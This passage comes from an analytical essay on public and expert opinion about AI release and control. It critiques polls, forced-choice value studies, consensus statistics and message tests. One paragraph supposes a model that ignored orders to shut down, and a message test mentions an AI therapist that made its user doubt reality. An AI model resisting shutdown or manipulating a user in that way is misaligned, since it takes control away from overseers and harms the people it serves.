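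The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar gap. Even among Republicans, 53% said the government had done too little about AI, but only 52% of those asked wanted the federal government to lead instead of the states. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which commissioned the Bryson Gillette survey, reports that adults' first choice to decide how advanced AI develops was international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

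In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. At least 47% of adults must therefore have disapproved of his handling of AI while also calling it highly important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue. People who disapproved of Trump's handling but wanted government control may have read "the government" as a regulator they would like to have, and a bill that gave the power to the present administration could lose the support of many of them.

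### Theories of partial agreement

People can settle a matter without agreeing on everything behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement. They may accept the same decision for different reasons. For example, someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears bank fraud could both support OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Or they may accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as people who believe in free speech disagree about pornography. The 8 in 10 who want human control agree on a principle, but agreement on specific cases would be more useful to a regulator who has to rule on one model soon.

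The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer described another kind of partial agreement, which they called meta-consensus. People who still disagree may accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that their opponents' factual beliefs are credible, or that they are choosing from the right set of options. Ana, who puts thorough testing first, and Ben, who puts equal access first, might accept each other's concerns as reasonable and agree that the choice is between a month of tests and a staged release. They can then bargain or vote. Some people who support human control may likewise recognise it as a legitimate value without putting it first.

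Written principles, like poll questions, can win agreement from people who read them differently. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. The documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. For example, two developers could both promise transparency, but one might publish its safety tests while the other only tells customers that they are talking to a machine.

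Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, explains why a longer list of principles doesn't solve this. The paper is about training chatbots, for which people or AI systems compare two answers and mark the better one. Razeghi draws on Buyl and colleagues, who sorted such comparisons into three types: those where all the relevant principles favour the same answer, those where principles conflict, as when "be helpful" favours one answer and "avoid harm" the other, and those where no principle favours either. The last two types were common, so somebody had to make a judgement that the principles didn't contain. The raters sometimes disagreed even where the principles seemed to favour one answer.

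A release law that required models to be both safe and widely available would leave the same gap. The two principles would conflict over GPT-6.2 Astra, which has mixed safety results, and whoever applied the law would decide which one took priority.

### What happened when Fathom added costs

Fathom, a non-profit, designed a survey to find out whether people still agree on principles when they have to give something up. The consultancy Forbes Tate Partners ran it online with 2,036 people between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* gives the same number of interviews for its previous survey, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

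Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it has an interest in the subject because it promotes checks by independent verification organisations. It has also published an analysis of its workshop on them. Fathom presented the results in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* while state lawmakers were considering bills to create a system of such checks.

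Respondents rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then rated them again with a cost attached, and finally chose between competing principles.

| Step | What people rated or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance alone | Child safety | 90% "very important" |
| | Community input in AI decisions | 43% "very important" |
| | Cheaper AI for schools and non-profits | 40% "very important" |
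| | Government-built public AI infrastructure | 36% "very important" |
| With a cost | Accountability, even if companies face liability risks | 87% important in total |
| | Trust and verification, even if innovation slows | 86% important in total |
| Either/or | Shared decision-making or leaving it to companies | 53% to 35% |
| | Public AI infrastructure or private companies | 50% to 37% |

In the first step, accountability for harm, verifiable standards and preserving human reasoning ranked just below child safety. Fathom reports that support barely changed when it added costs and that equal access and public investment stayed at the bottom of every ranking, so the order seems stable at both ends. Fathom's summary doesn't give the positions of the principles in between before and after costs were added.

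The claim that support barely moved is harder to judge. The summary gives no earlier totals for accountability and verification. The figures from after respondents heard about the costs are also totals, which presumably combine "very important" and "somewhat important", so they could stay nearly the same even if many people moved from one answer to the other. In an invented example, 80% of respondents first call verification very important and 8% call it somewhat important. After they hear about the cost, 50% call it very important and 36% somewhat important. The total falls only from 88% to 86%, but strong support falls by 30 points.

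The downsides were mild, too. Most respondents sacrifice nothing when a company risks liability, and many may not mind slower innovation if they already think AI is moving too fast. A parent who had to wait a year for a tutoring program their child needed would be affected more personally.

#### Where the agreement broke

Child safety had the strongest support of all the principles, at 90%, but Fathom describes the public as split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. A legislator who cited the 90% as support for checks before launch would be claiming an agreement that Fathom didn't find.

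People were even more divided over slowing AGI. While 83% supported slowing its development until the risks are better understood, 47% supported international coordination, and 34% did if it required the United States to give up some control. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 49% of the sample want a slowdown but don't support coordination on those terms. Some of them may hope that American companies will slow down alone, and others may not have thought about China until it came up in the question.

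Republicans were the only group to prefer national control to international coordination on AGI. The heaviest users of AI were the most willing to accept less governance in exchange for speed. By contrast, every jobs policy Fathom tested had majority support, from retraining (84%) to a public fund that shares wealth created by AI (71%). A legislator who can pay for only one of these policies still can't tell from majority support which to choose.

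### Forcing a choice between five values

When people rate values, they can call all of them important. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) instead made people choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. The study shows how people who endorse the same values can disagree when those values conflict, though it covers how an AI model should behave in a conversation, not whether a company should release it.

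The study recruited 1,789 US adults online and analysed the answers of 1,649. Each person read ten scenarios, one for each pair of values, and saw each scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. In one scenario, a user with little savings and no new job asks an AI model to write a resignation letter after a bad day. The model can first go through the financial consequences with the user (counted as helpfulness) or write the letter as requested (counted as autonomy).

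On average, people made the same choice both times in 79% of the pairs. In the others they took nine seconds longer, which Mitic and colleagues interpret as indifference between the two options, not carelessness. The value each person favored most often varied widely.

| Value | Share of people who put it first | Average lead over their next value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 7.9 points |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 11.3 points |
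| Autonomy | 19.2% | 15.4 points |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 7.8 points |
| Equity | 7.6% | 20.3 points |

No value came first for even a third of the participants, and many people barely had a first choice. A person's score for a value is the percentage of their consistent choices that it won. Nobody had more than ten consistent choices, so each win was worth at least 10 points, and any clear favourite led by at least 10 points. The average lead in the "safety first" group was 7.9 points, so at least a fifth of that group had a tie at the top.

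How the researchers broke ties could therefore change the shares. The study lists the values as safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and the average leads rise in almost exactly that order. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if ties went to the value listed first, which would make safety's share too high and equity's too low.

Mitic and colleagues recruited at least 100 people in each of five categories of political identity across the spectrum. They asked about values directly and used political identity to compare participants. Because they recruited people to fill these categories, the shares in the table describe their sample, not the American public.

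The resignation scenario also shows how much the results depend on what people take the labels to mean. A tired user might say that writing the letter is the helpful thing to do. The study would record that choice as favoring autonomy over helpfulness, although the person had just understood "helpful" differently. Forced choices can reveal priorities only if people and researchers give the values the same meaning.

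### A statistical test for one shared set of answers

Anthropologists who ask villagers which plants cure a fever often don't know the local answers. A. Kimball Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory for such problems. It estimates the answers from the pattern of agreement between people and tests whether one shared set of answers could have produced that pattern.

In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, person *i* knows the group's answer with probability *D*ᵢ and otherwise guesses. Two people then agree with probability

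*m* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ) / 2

because they match for certain when both know the answer and half the time when at least one guesses. Rearranging gives *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = 2*m* − 1, so the researcher can work out the product from how often two people agree.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 82% of the questions, and so do Carla and Dan. Each pair's product is 0.64, so both people in each pair must know a good part of the answers they share. If all four drew on one set of answers, Ana and Carla would have to agree more than half the time. If they agree on only 50%, their product is zero, which contradicts the results for the other two pairs, so the four must be using at least two sets of answers. With hundreds of people, the researcher checks whether one dominant factor can explain all the correlations between them.

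*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) applied a more flexible version to a September 2021 survey of 2,105 US adults. This version handles graded answers and estimates the number of groups from the data. The 62 survey items covered possible harms (including AI becoming uncontrollable) and benefits, responsible and irresponsible uses, regulation, and trust.

They found four groups with shared beliefs, made up of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. By these counts, the largest group is 57.8% of the sample, although the paper gives 55.3%. The group of 166 was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and the group of 218 was consistently more negative. Americans in 2021 therefore didn't share one set of beliefs about responsible AI, but part of the division probably came from general optimism or pessimism rather than disagreement over any particular principle.

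The method compares the answers people select, so it can show that people's answers differ more easily than it can prove that people who give the same answer mean the same thing. If Theusch and a software engineer both say that uncontrollable AI is very concerning, it counts them as agreeing, even if Theusch is thinking of killer robots and the engineer is thinking of a program that deletes a database.

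### What AI leaders and experts mean by control and limits

People who shape AI also speak of keeping it under control, but they may mean something different from what the public means. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) used an interactive website to ask 330 Americans about their fears and hopes for AI. The sample matched the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. They compared the answers with the opinions of 100 influential people in AI selected by *Time* magazine in 2023.

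The public feared losing control to AI and saw few benefits, while the influential people emphasized regulation more and saw many benefits. Both groups could endorse "keep AI under human control", but the public would want assurance that the machines can't escape, and the influential people would want rules that let development continue.

The comparison has a weakness because the public answered the website's questions, while the influential people's opinions came from magazine interviews about their own achievements. A founder may mention benefits more often in such an interview than in a survey. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that the influential people stress regulation to distract from making money, but this is a guess about motives that the interviews can't confirm.

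Among AI leaders, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires agreed more with the public. Influential women and people of colour often held different views from women and people of colour in the public. A government advised by a diverse panel of AI leaders might therefore still misunderstand what most people mean by control.

#### A limit without a level

Experts who know the vocabulary have a similar problem with thresholds. A threshold is a point, set in advance, above which a developer must take further safety measures. In autumn 2024, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

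| Statement about thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | +1.56 |
| Governments should be able to enforce them | +1.46 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify the limits, but the survey had no question about where the limits should be. One expert might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps to kill many people, and another only one in a million. Both could give the first two statements in the table a +2. The experts also agreed that someone should justify each threshold, but not on how to justify it. Almost a third of them neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

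Experts outside the private sector tended to support separate thresholds for open models (+0.52), while those in the private sector tended to oppose them (−0.42). Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold as a level of ability considered together with the safeguards, but noted that others use the term for ability alone. GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill reached OpenAI's Critical level, so a rule about ability alone might have kept the model inside the company, while a rule that takes safeguards into account could have allowed the release that OpenAI made. Two officials could both vote for a "capability threshold" and only later discover that they had supported different outcomes.

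### When vague agreement is enough

Agreement on a vague principle can still be real. Many people probably have no settled reading of "human control", rather than one that secretly conflicts with their neighbours'. A voter can reasonably want AI to be safe and leave the details to specialists, just as a patient can insist on a safe operation without knowing what dose of anaesthetic is safe.

Legislators also often pass laws on this basis. The European Union's AI Act, for example, leaves much of the detail to a separate code of practice. If parliaments had to agree on every test and number first, they might never pass anything, and the numbers would be out of date within a year. Another advantage, according to Sunstein, is that such agreements let people with very different beliefs live under the same law without giving up their deepest convictions.

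A vague principle can also rule some things out. If a company wanted to publish the weights of a model that had ignored orders to shut down, all five readings of human control would count against the release, including the one based on distrust of powerful companies, because nobody would control such a model. A law against such releases could have real public support, even though the same people would disagree about releasing a model that obeys.

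The argument is much weaker when people mainly disagree about the details. A child safety law that left the timing of checks to an agency would let the agency decide the question on which Fathom found the public split. Razeghi similarly argues that the raters who settle conflicts between a chatbot's principles hold the real power. Courts also interpret general rules, but judges publish their reasons and other judges can review them. A vague law would be easier to accept if an AI agency also had to publish its reasons and have them reviewed.

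The risk of postponing the details also depends on the kind of release. An agency that interprets "human control" too loosely can tighten the rule after the first bad case, but that is too late for open weights that have already been released. Legislators therefore have more reason to settle the term's meaning in advance for open-weight models.

### How to tell real agreement from apparent agreement

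#### Paraphrase

A pollster can give randomly chosen groups different versions of the principle. One group rates "people must always be able to switch an AI system off", another "a person must approve each important decision" and a third "an elected government must be able to stop a release". If support stays near 80% for one version and drops to 50% for another, agreement with the original sentence covered more than one opinion.

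If all three get 80%, people may want all of them, or they may just say yes to anything that sounds careful. A fourth version that takes the opposite position, such as "no government should be able to take an AI model away from people who have it", would help distinguish these explanations. The AI Policy Institute's questions on oversight can't serve as this test because they differ in policy as well as wording. Mitic and colleagues had the language model Mistral Large paraphrase each scenario 20 times, but they gave the paraphrases only to AI models and showed people the original.

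#### Cost

Survey questions should describe a downside that would affect the respondent, and the size of that downside should vary. For example, some respondents could read that a rule would mean a one-month delay to a model that finds new medicines, and others that the delay would be six months or two years. If one group stops supporting the rule at one month and another still supports it at two years, they have different priorities, even if both first called safety very important. The pollster should also report "very important" and "somewhat important" separately.

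#### Judgements about cases

Researchers can also describe a release and ask people to allow or block it. If a share *p* of those who endorse the principle would allow it, two of them picked at random give the same verdict with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If 90% of people who endorse human control give the same answer about a release, two of them picked at random will agree 82% of the time. With an even split, they will agree 50% of the time. The researcher should also ask people who reject the principle. If they allow the release just as often, endorsing human control makes no visible difference to the decision.

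The cases should show which meaning a person has in mind. Someone who would let a company run an obedient model on its own servers but not release the weights probably cares about approval or recall. Someone who would allow the open weights but not the company-hosted model is more likely to fear concentrated power.

#### Follow-up interviews

An interviewer can ask people what they had in mind before showing them anyone else's definition. Researchers using Q methodology do this too, because people may read even a consensus statement differently. At least two readers should then sort the explanations independently, without knowing how each person judged the cases.

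Putting the explanations next to the verdicts shows what kind of agreement there is.

| Explanations | Verdicts on the case | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | People share a reading and apply it alike |
| Different | Similar | People agree on the outcome for their own reasons, which is enough for a rule about such cases |
| Similar | Different | People differ in priorities or in whom they trust to apply the principle |
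| Different | Different | People share little more than the sentence |

When people give similar explanations but reach different verdicts, the researcher can change the reviewer in the description from a federal agency to an independent laboratory and ask again. If the verdicts then converge, the dispute was about the institution. If they don't, the researcher can change the length of the delay to test whether people disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

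## Whether viewpoints hold across time, wording and countries

A viewpoint can be stable within a person, from one period to another, or across countries, and testing each kind of stability requires different data. A person may explain what human control means one way in October and another way in March. Answers from the summer of 2026 might reflect a passing alarm, or a pattern that exists in only one country.

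| What stays the same | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's view | A panel, which interviews the same people again | Ana puts testing first in March and equal access first in September |
| The share of the population with each view | Repeated polls with the same question | Support for outside testing falls from 60% to 45% |
| The groups that researchers find | A replication with a new sample | One team finds six groups and the next finds four |

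The share of people who hold a view can stay the same even when individuals change their minds. Suppose that 60 of 100 people rank outside testing first in March and 60 do so in September, but 15 of the original 60 no longer do and 15 others now do. Two polls would show no change, although 30 people have switched.

### The same people, four months apart

No study appears to have followed the same people's viewpoints on release over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. The centre interviewed 1,241 US adults in February or March and again in June or July, and 93% of the spring sample took part both times.

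The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, 0.55 for new data centres nearby, and 0.66 for how often they used AI. Opinions about AI's effect were therefore about as steady as people's reports of their own AI use.

The centre also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share of panel members who said "too little" rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1), so there may have been no overall change. Opposition to new data centres rose by 12.5 points, well beyond sampling error.

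The width of these intervals gives a rough idea of how many people switched. If *u* is the share who moved towards an answer and *v* the share who moved away from it, then

margin = 1.96 × √(*k* × (*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of people and *k* is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. The centre gives *k* as 1.67 for its summer sample. Assuming that this also holds for the panel, about 15% of people moved towards "too little" regulation and 12% moved away. On data centres, about 19% moved towards opposition and 7% moved away. Roughly a quarter of the panel switched on each question, but only the changes on data centres went mostly one way.

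Some of this switching is probably noise, since people with weak opinions may choose differently on different days. A third interview would help separate noise from real changes of opinion, because someone who has changed their mind should give the new answer again.

Even if people answer questions about regulation in general the same way over time, we learn little about their views on release. A panel survey on release would need to repeatedly make the same people choose between testing, speed and access, or have them rank the same statements each time.

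### The Reuters/Ipsos series

In March 2026, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos began asking Americans whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. The Straits Times reported that the share who said negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of ±3 points.

The margin of error for a change between two separate polls is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the polls' margins. If the August poll also had a margin of ±3 points, the margin for the change would be ±4.2 points. If the August poll was larger and had a margin of ±2, the margin for the change would be ±3.6. The three-point rise is smaller than both, so it could be due to chance.

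The three-point rise could also be real, since two polls with margins of error of ±3 points would detect a true rise of that size less than a third of the time. The record high doesn't settle whether opinion changed. If the pollsters had asked the question seven times and opinion had never moved, the latest result would still have about a one in seven chance of being the highest.

In the same September poll, 55% called a slowdown good, 13% called it bad, and 32% were unsure or didn't answer. Among people who took a side, 81% (55/68) favoured a slowdown, but that figure excludes the 32%, some of whom may have wanted to know how long a slowdown would last or whether China would join it.

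Reuters/Ipsos polls from 2023 to 2026 show little change in the fear of losing control of AI. In early October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025 (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, though that question was worded differently (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023).

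By contrast, opposition to letting the government use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57% between August 2025 and October 2026. Each poll included about 4,500 adults and had a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. People can evidently change their minds about a particular use of AI while their general fear of it stays the same.

### Whether the summer's events changed opinion

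The Hugging Face break-in, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared human extinction, and the companies' calls for a slowdown all reached the news within about two months. Campaigns for the midterm elections and fights over data centres were under way too. Even a clear change in the polls wouldn't show which of these had caused it.

Much of the concern also came earlier. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans' views of AI were souring. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of respondents in a May Economist/YouGov poll said AI development was moving too fast. In June, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*.

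The difference between the 71% from May and AP-NORC's 64% for October more likely comes from the wording and the samples than from the incidents having calmed people down. The same caution applies to comparisons that seem to show rising alarm.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Comparing their views with those of people who hadn't followed it would not isolate the effect of the calls, because people who read about AI differ in other ways. A survey that was already interviewing a random set of people each day when the news broke would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare answers from just before and just after the news, although another event that week could also have affected the answers.

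#### Republicans and regulation

Many Republicans favoured safeguards before the summer. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned in May, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported federal testing of advanced AI for national security risks before public release. The question described this as a plan President Trump was considering, which probably increased their support. Fox News (2026) also found in May that 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

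In October, 61% of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that they supported stricter regulation. That is 16 points lower than the May figure, but the questions concern different things, so the gap doesn't show that support fell. Annenberg repeated its question, and the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%. With about 500 Republicans in each wave, a change of up to roughly eight points could be chance. The interviews also ended on 19 July, before the full extent of the Hugging Face incident was known.

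Other measures give mixed results. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year. Yet Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Democrats' growing scepticism of the industry could have widened that gap even if Republicans' opinion of OpenAI didn't improve.

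The party in power may matter more than the incidents. Republicans were more often concerned about AI than Democrats from 2021, but by June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% and 51% (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. This reversal followed Trump's return to office, which fits the idea that people judge a regulator by who runs it, though other things changed over the same years.

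Republicans may well have moved towards regulation, but none of these polls shows that the events of the summer were the cause. Repeating the May questions word for word, including the ARI question's mention of Trump, would be a better test.

### How answer options change the result

Four polls from 2026 asked whether AI is good or bad overall.

| Poll | Negative | Positive | Neither, equal or unsure |
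|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg, June–July: impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September: impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October: good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | About 1% |

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported the last of these, in which almost everyone took a side. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the positive share was 31 points higher. If the samples were otherwise alike, undecided people leaned towards "good" when they had to choose. The rise in the negative share to 57% would then be mostly a product of the answer options, and not proof that opinion had turned against AI within weeks.

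The trend in Gallup's polling depends on which years are compared. The share of adults who saw AI as doing more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so it rose sharply from 2025 but barely changed from 2023. Among adults under 30, though, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. If they are about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from roughly 43% to 37%, which means young adults went from less negative than their elders to more negative.

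People also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. The Sentience Institute, which ran the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% were opposed when the question asked about opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, so if everyone had an opinion, at least 8% would agree with either version. A majority would still support regulation without them, but if support were near 50%, the same correction might remove the majority.

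Comparing answers to different questions can produce badly wrong trends. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that a Seismic Foundation survey found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by Seismic staff, puts such concern at a steady 60% or so. The Reuters/Ipsos results fit the paper's account much better.

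### What message tests found

Experiments can show whether a message changes opinion, because researchers control who receives it. Much of this research comes from groups that want to persuade people, so the messages they choose to test need as much attention as their results.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI safeguards, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18).

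Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about extinction scored lowest. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could lower a theme's average. Mental health scored low mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Better wording might have changed the ranking of the themes.

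This method also measures only relative appeal. People had to pick something, so the top message could win even if it moved no one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no message, and measured what people expected to do rather than what they did.

A British trial by the Social Change Lab, which the LessWrong essay summarises, came closer to measuring action. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms, and over a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, but jobs came first in the American one and well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no theme on the environment, so this difference doesn't show that Americans and Britons care about different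 things.

A message may change what people believe even if it doesn't make them act. According to the same essay, experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as job losses. The experiments don't show how long the added concern lasts, or whether it changes what people want done about an AI release.

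#### Dial groups before and after the Hugging Face news

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to scripts in favour of AI safeguards. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the script instead told the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and the firm reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect.

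The result is plausible, because a real break-in is easier to believe than a forecast by someone who sells AI. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. It doesn't say how many people took part or mention a comparison group that heard the old script in August. New participants or other news could explain some of the difference.

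Most participants had not heard about the break-in before their session. If the same was true of the wider public, the incident can't have directly changed many minds by mid-August, however frightening people found it once told.

Conservatives accepted government regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, to "more regulation" in general. In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid progress but described the script's arguments as weak, so the groups never heard a strong case against the safeguards.

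*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, is a useful contrast because it isn't a campaign test. It surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also from the University of Maryland, reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but that majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI. Support that lasts after people hear an opposing argument is more likely to last in a real political debate, though opponents there also have money to repeat the argument.

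### Comparing Germany and the United States

A viewpoint found in one country may be missing in another, or may only look different because of how researchers measured it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service.

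| Feature | US | Germany | US, relative to its average | Germany, relative to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 | +0.58 | +0.24 |
| Measures against dangerous or illegal content | 5.65 | 5.29 | +0.21 | +0.39 |
| Less bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | −0.89 | −0.47 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that Americans support the first three features more strongly than Germans do, which is correct for the raw ratings. But Americans rated all four features higher. The last two columns adjust for this by subtracting each country's average across the four features, and they show that Germans put safety first while Americans put accuracy first. If Americans simply use the top of a scale more readily, Germans may give safety a higher priority than Americans do. Asking people to rank the features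 would test this.

Differences in experience with AI further complicate the comparison. In the German sample, 26.8% never used AI tools, compared with 10.8% in the American one. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a source may rate accuracy highly for that reason, while a non-user has to imagine the problem. After Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accounted for how often people used AI, Americans still rated accuracy 0.82 points higher. But people who use AI equally often may use it for different tasks, such as translation or medical questions, which call for different safeguards.

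How often people used AI also predicted their ratings more strongly in Germany than in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that opinions become more uniform once a technology is common. The difference could also come from the samples. The American respondents came from Prolific, a website whose members take part in online studies. These members may be unusually familiar with new technology, even if they rarely use AI. The German respondents came from a different company, Bilendi. The researchers set quotas for political affiliation only in the United States and for region only in Germany.

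Translation can also create differences. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so a question about whether a model's "safety" should delay its release could make some Germans think of hackers. A translator working on an English question about "holding companies responsible" would have to choose between *Verantwortung*, which can mean responsibility or accountability, and *Haftung*, which means legal liability. Having a second translator put the German back into English catches some errors, but interviewing respondents about how they understood the question catches more, because even a correct translation can bring different examples to mind.

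The study covers the output of AI services, so it can't show whether Germans and Americans disagree about release. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment can't show this either.

### Whether a new sample gives the same groups

The Seismic Foundation also looked for groups, surveying about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 sliders. Software reduced the sliders to a few underlying dimensions, then sorted respondents into 20 segments, the number that best balanced fit and simplicity.

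Trippenbach and colleagues highlight two of the 20 groups as likely to act. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI heavily but fear for their jobs. World Guardians feel more secure in their jobs and worry more about society and future generations. In Diffusion's UK scheme, both might count as people who want strong rules, though the Urbanites could resemble Hopeful Regulators and the Guardians could resemble Pragmatic Sceptics.

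One study can describe a public with six groups and another can describe the same public with 20, which makes it hard to say whether one confirms the other. For a proper replication, a researcher would publish the questions and the rule that assigns people to groups, and another team would apply the same clustering method to a new sample. That team would then assign each new respondent to a group under both the old rule and the new one, and count how often the assignments match. Nobody appears to have done this for viewpoints on release. Flanders and Nungsari redrew their World Values Survey profiles with the same people, and leave-one-out tests in Q studies also reuse the original participants, so neither shows what a new sample would produce.

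### The case against surveys, and for them

Some researchers think better questions and samples won't be enough. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and examined their own pilot survey in six countries. They argue that such surveys often apply Western assumptions about ethics in places where people think differently, and that researchers report their methods inconsistently.

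In the review, 14 of the 44 papers claimed a representative sample, but they used the term in different ways. Eleven papers had no author from the countries they studied, and 38 reported no participant feedback on the design. A sample can match the census on age and sex and still leave out people who distrust researchers. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, although results for the majority group didn't differ in this way.

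The same could happen in polls about release. A national average might hide the opinions of a small group that a model especially affects, such as migrants whose applications an AI system screens. Weighting can't recover the views of people who refused to answer, or add an answer option that the pollster never thought of.

Surveys also leave most of the power with whoever writes the questions. Tahaei and colleagues refer to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, whose eight rungs run from least to most influence. Surveys are on the fourth rung, consultation. In this view, asking people's opinions is legitimate but not sufficient, because officials can ignore the answers. The paper recommends designing surveys with the communities they concern, and using partnerships or committees in which people share in decisions.

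Those alternatives also have a selection problem. A committee on AI release would attract people with time, confidence and strong opinions, and companies could send well-prepared representatives. A random survey can reach a truck driver who would never attend a hearing and count his answer as much as a lobbyist's. Polls also make it harder for politicians to misrepresent the public, for instance by claiming that Republican voters oppose all AI regulation.

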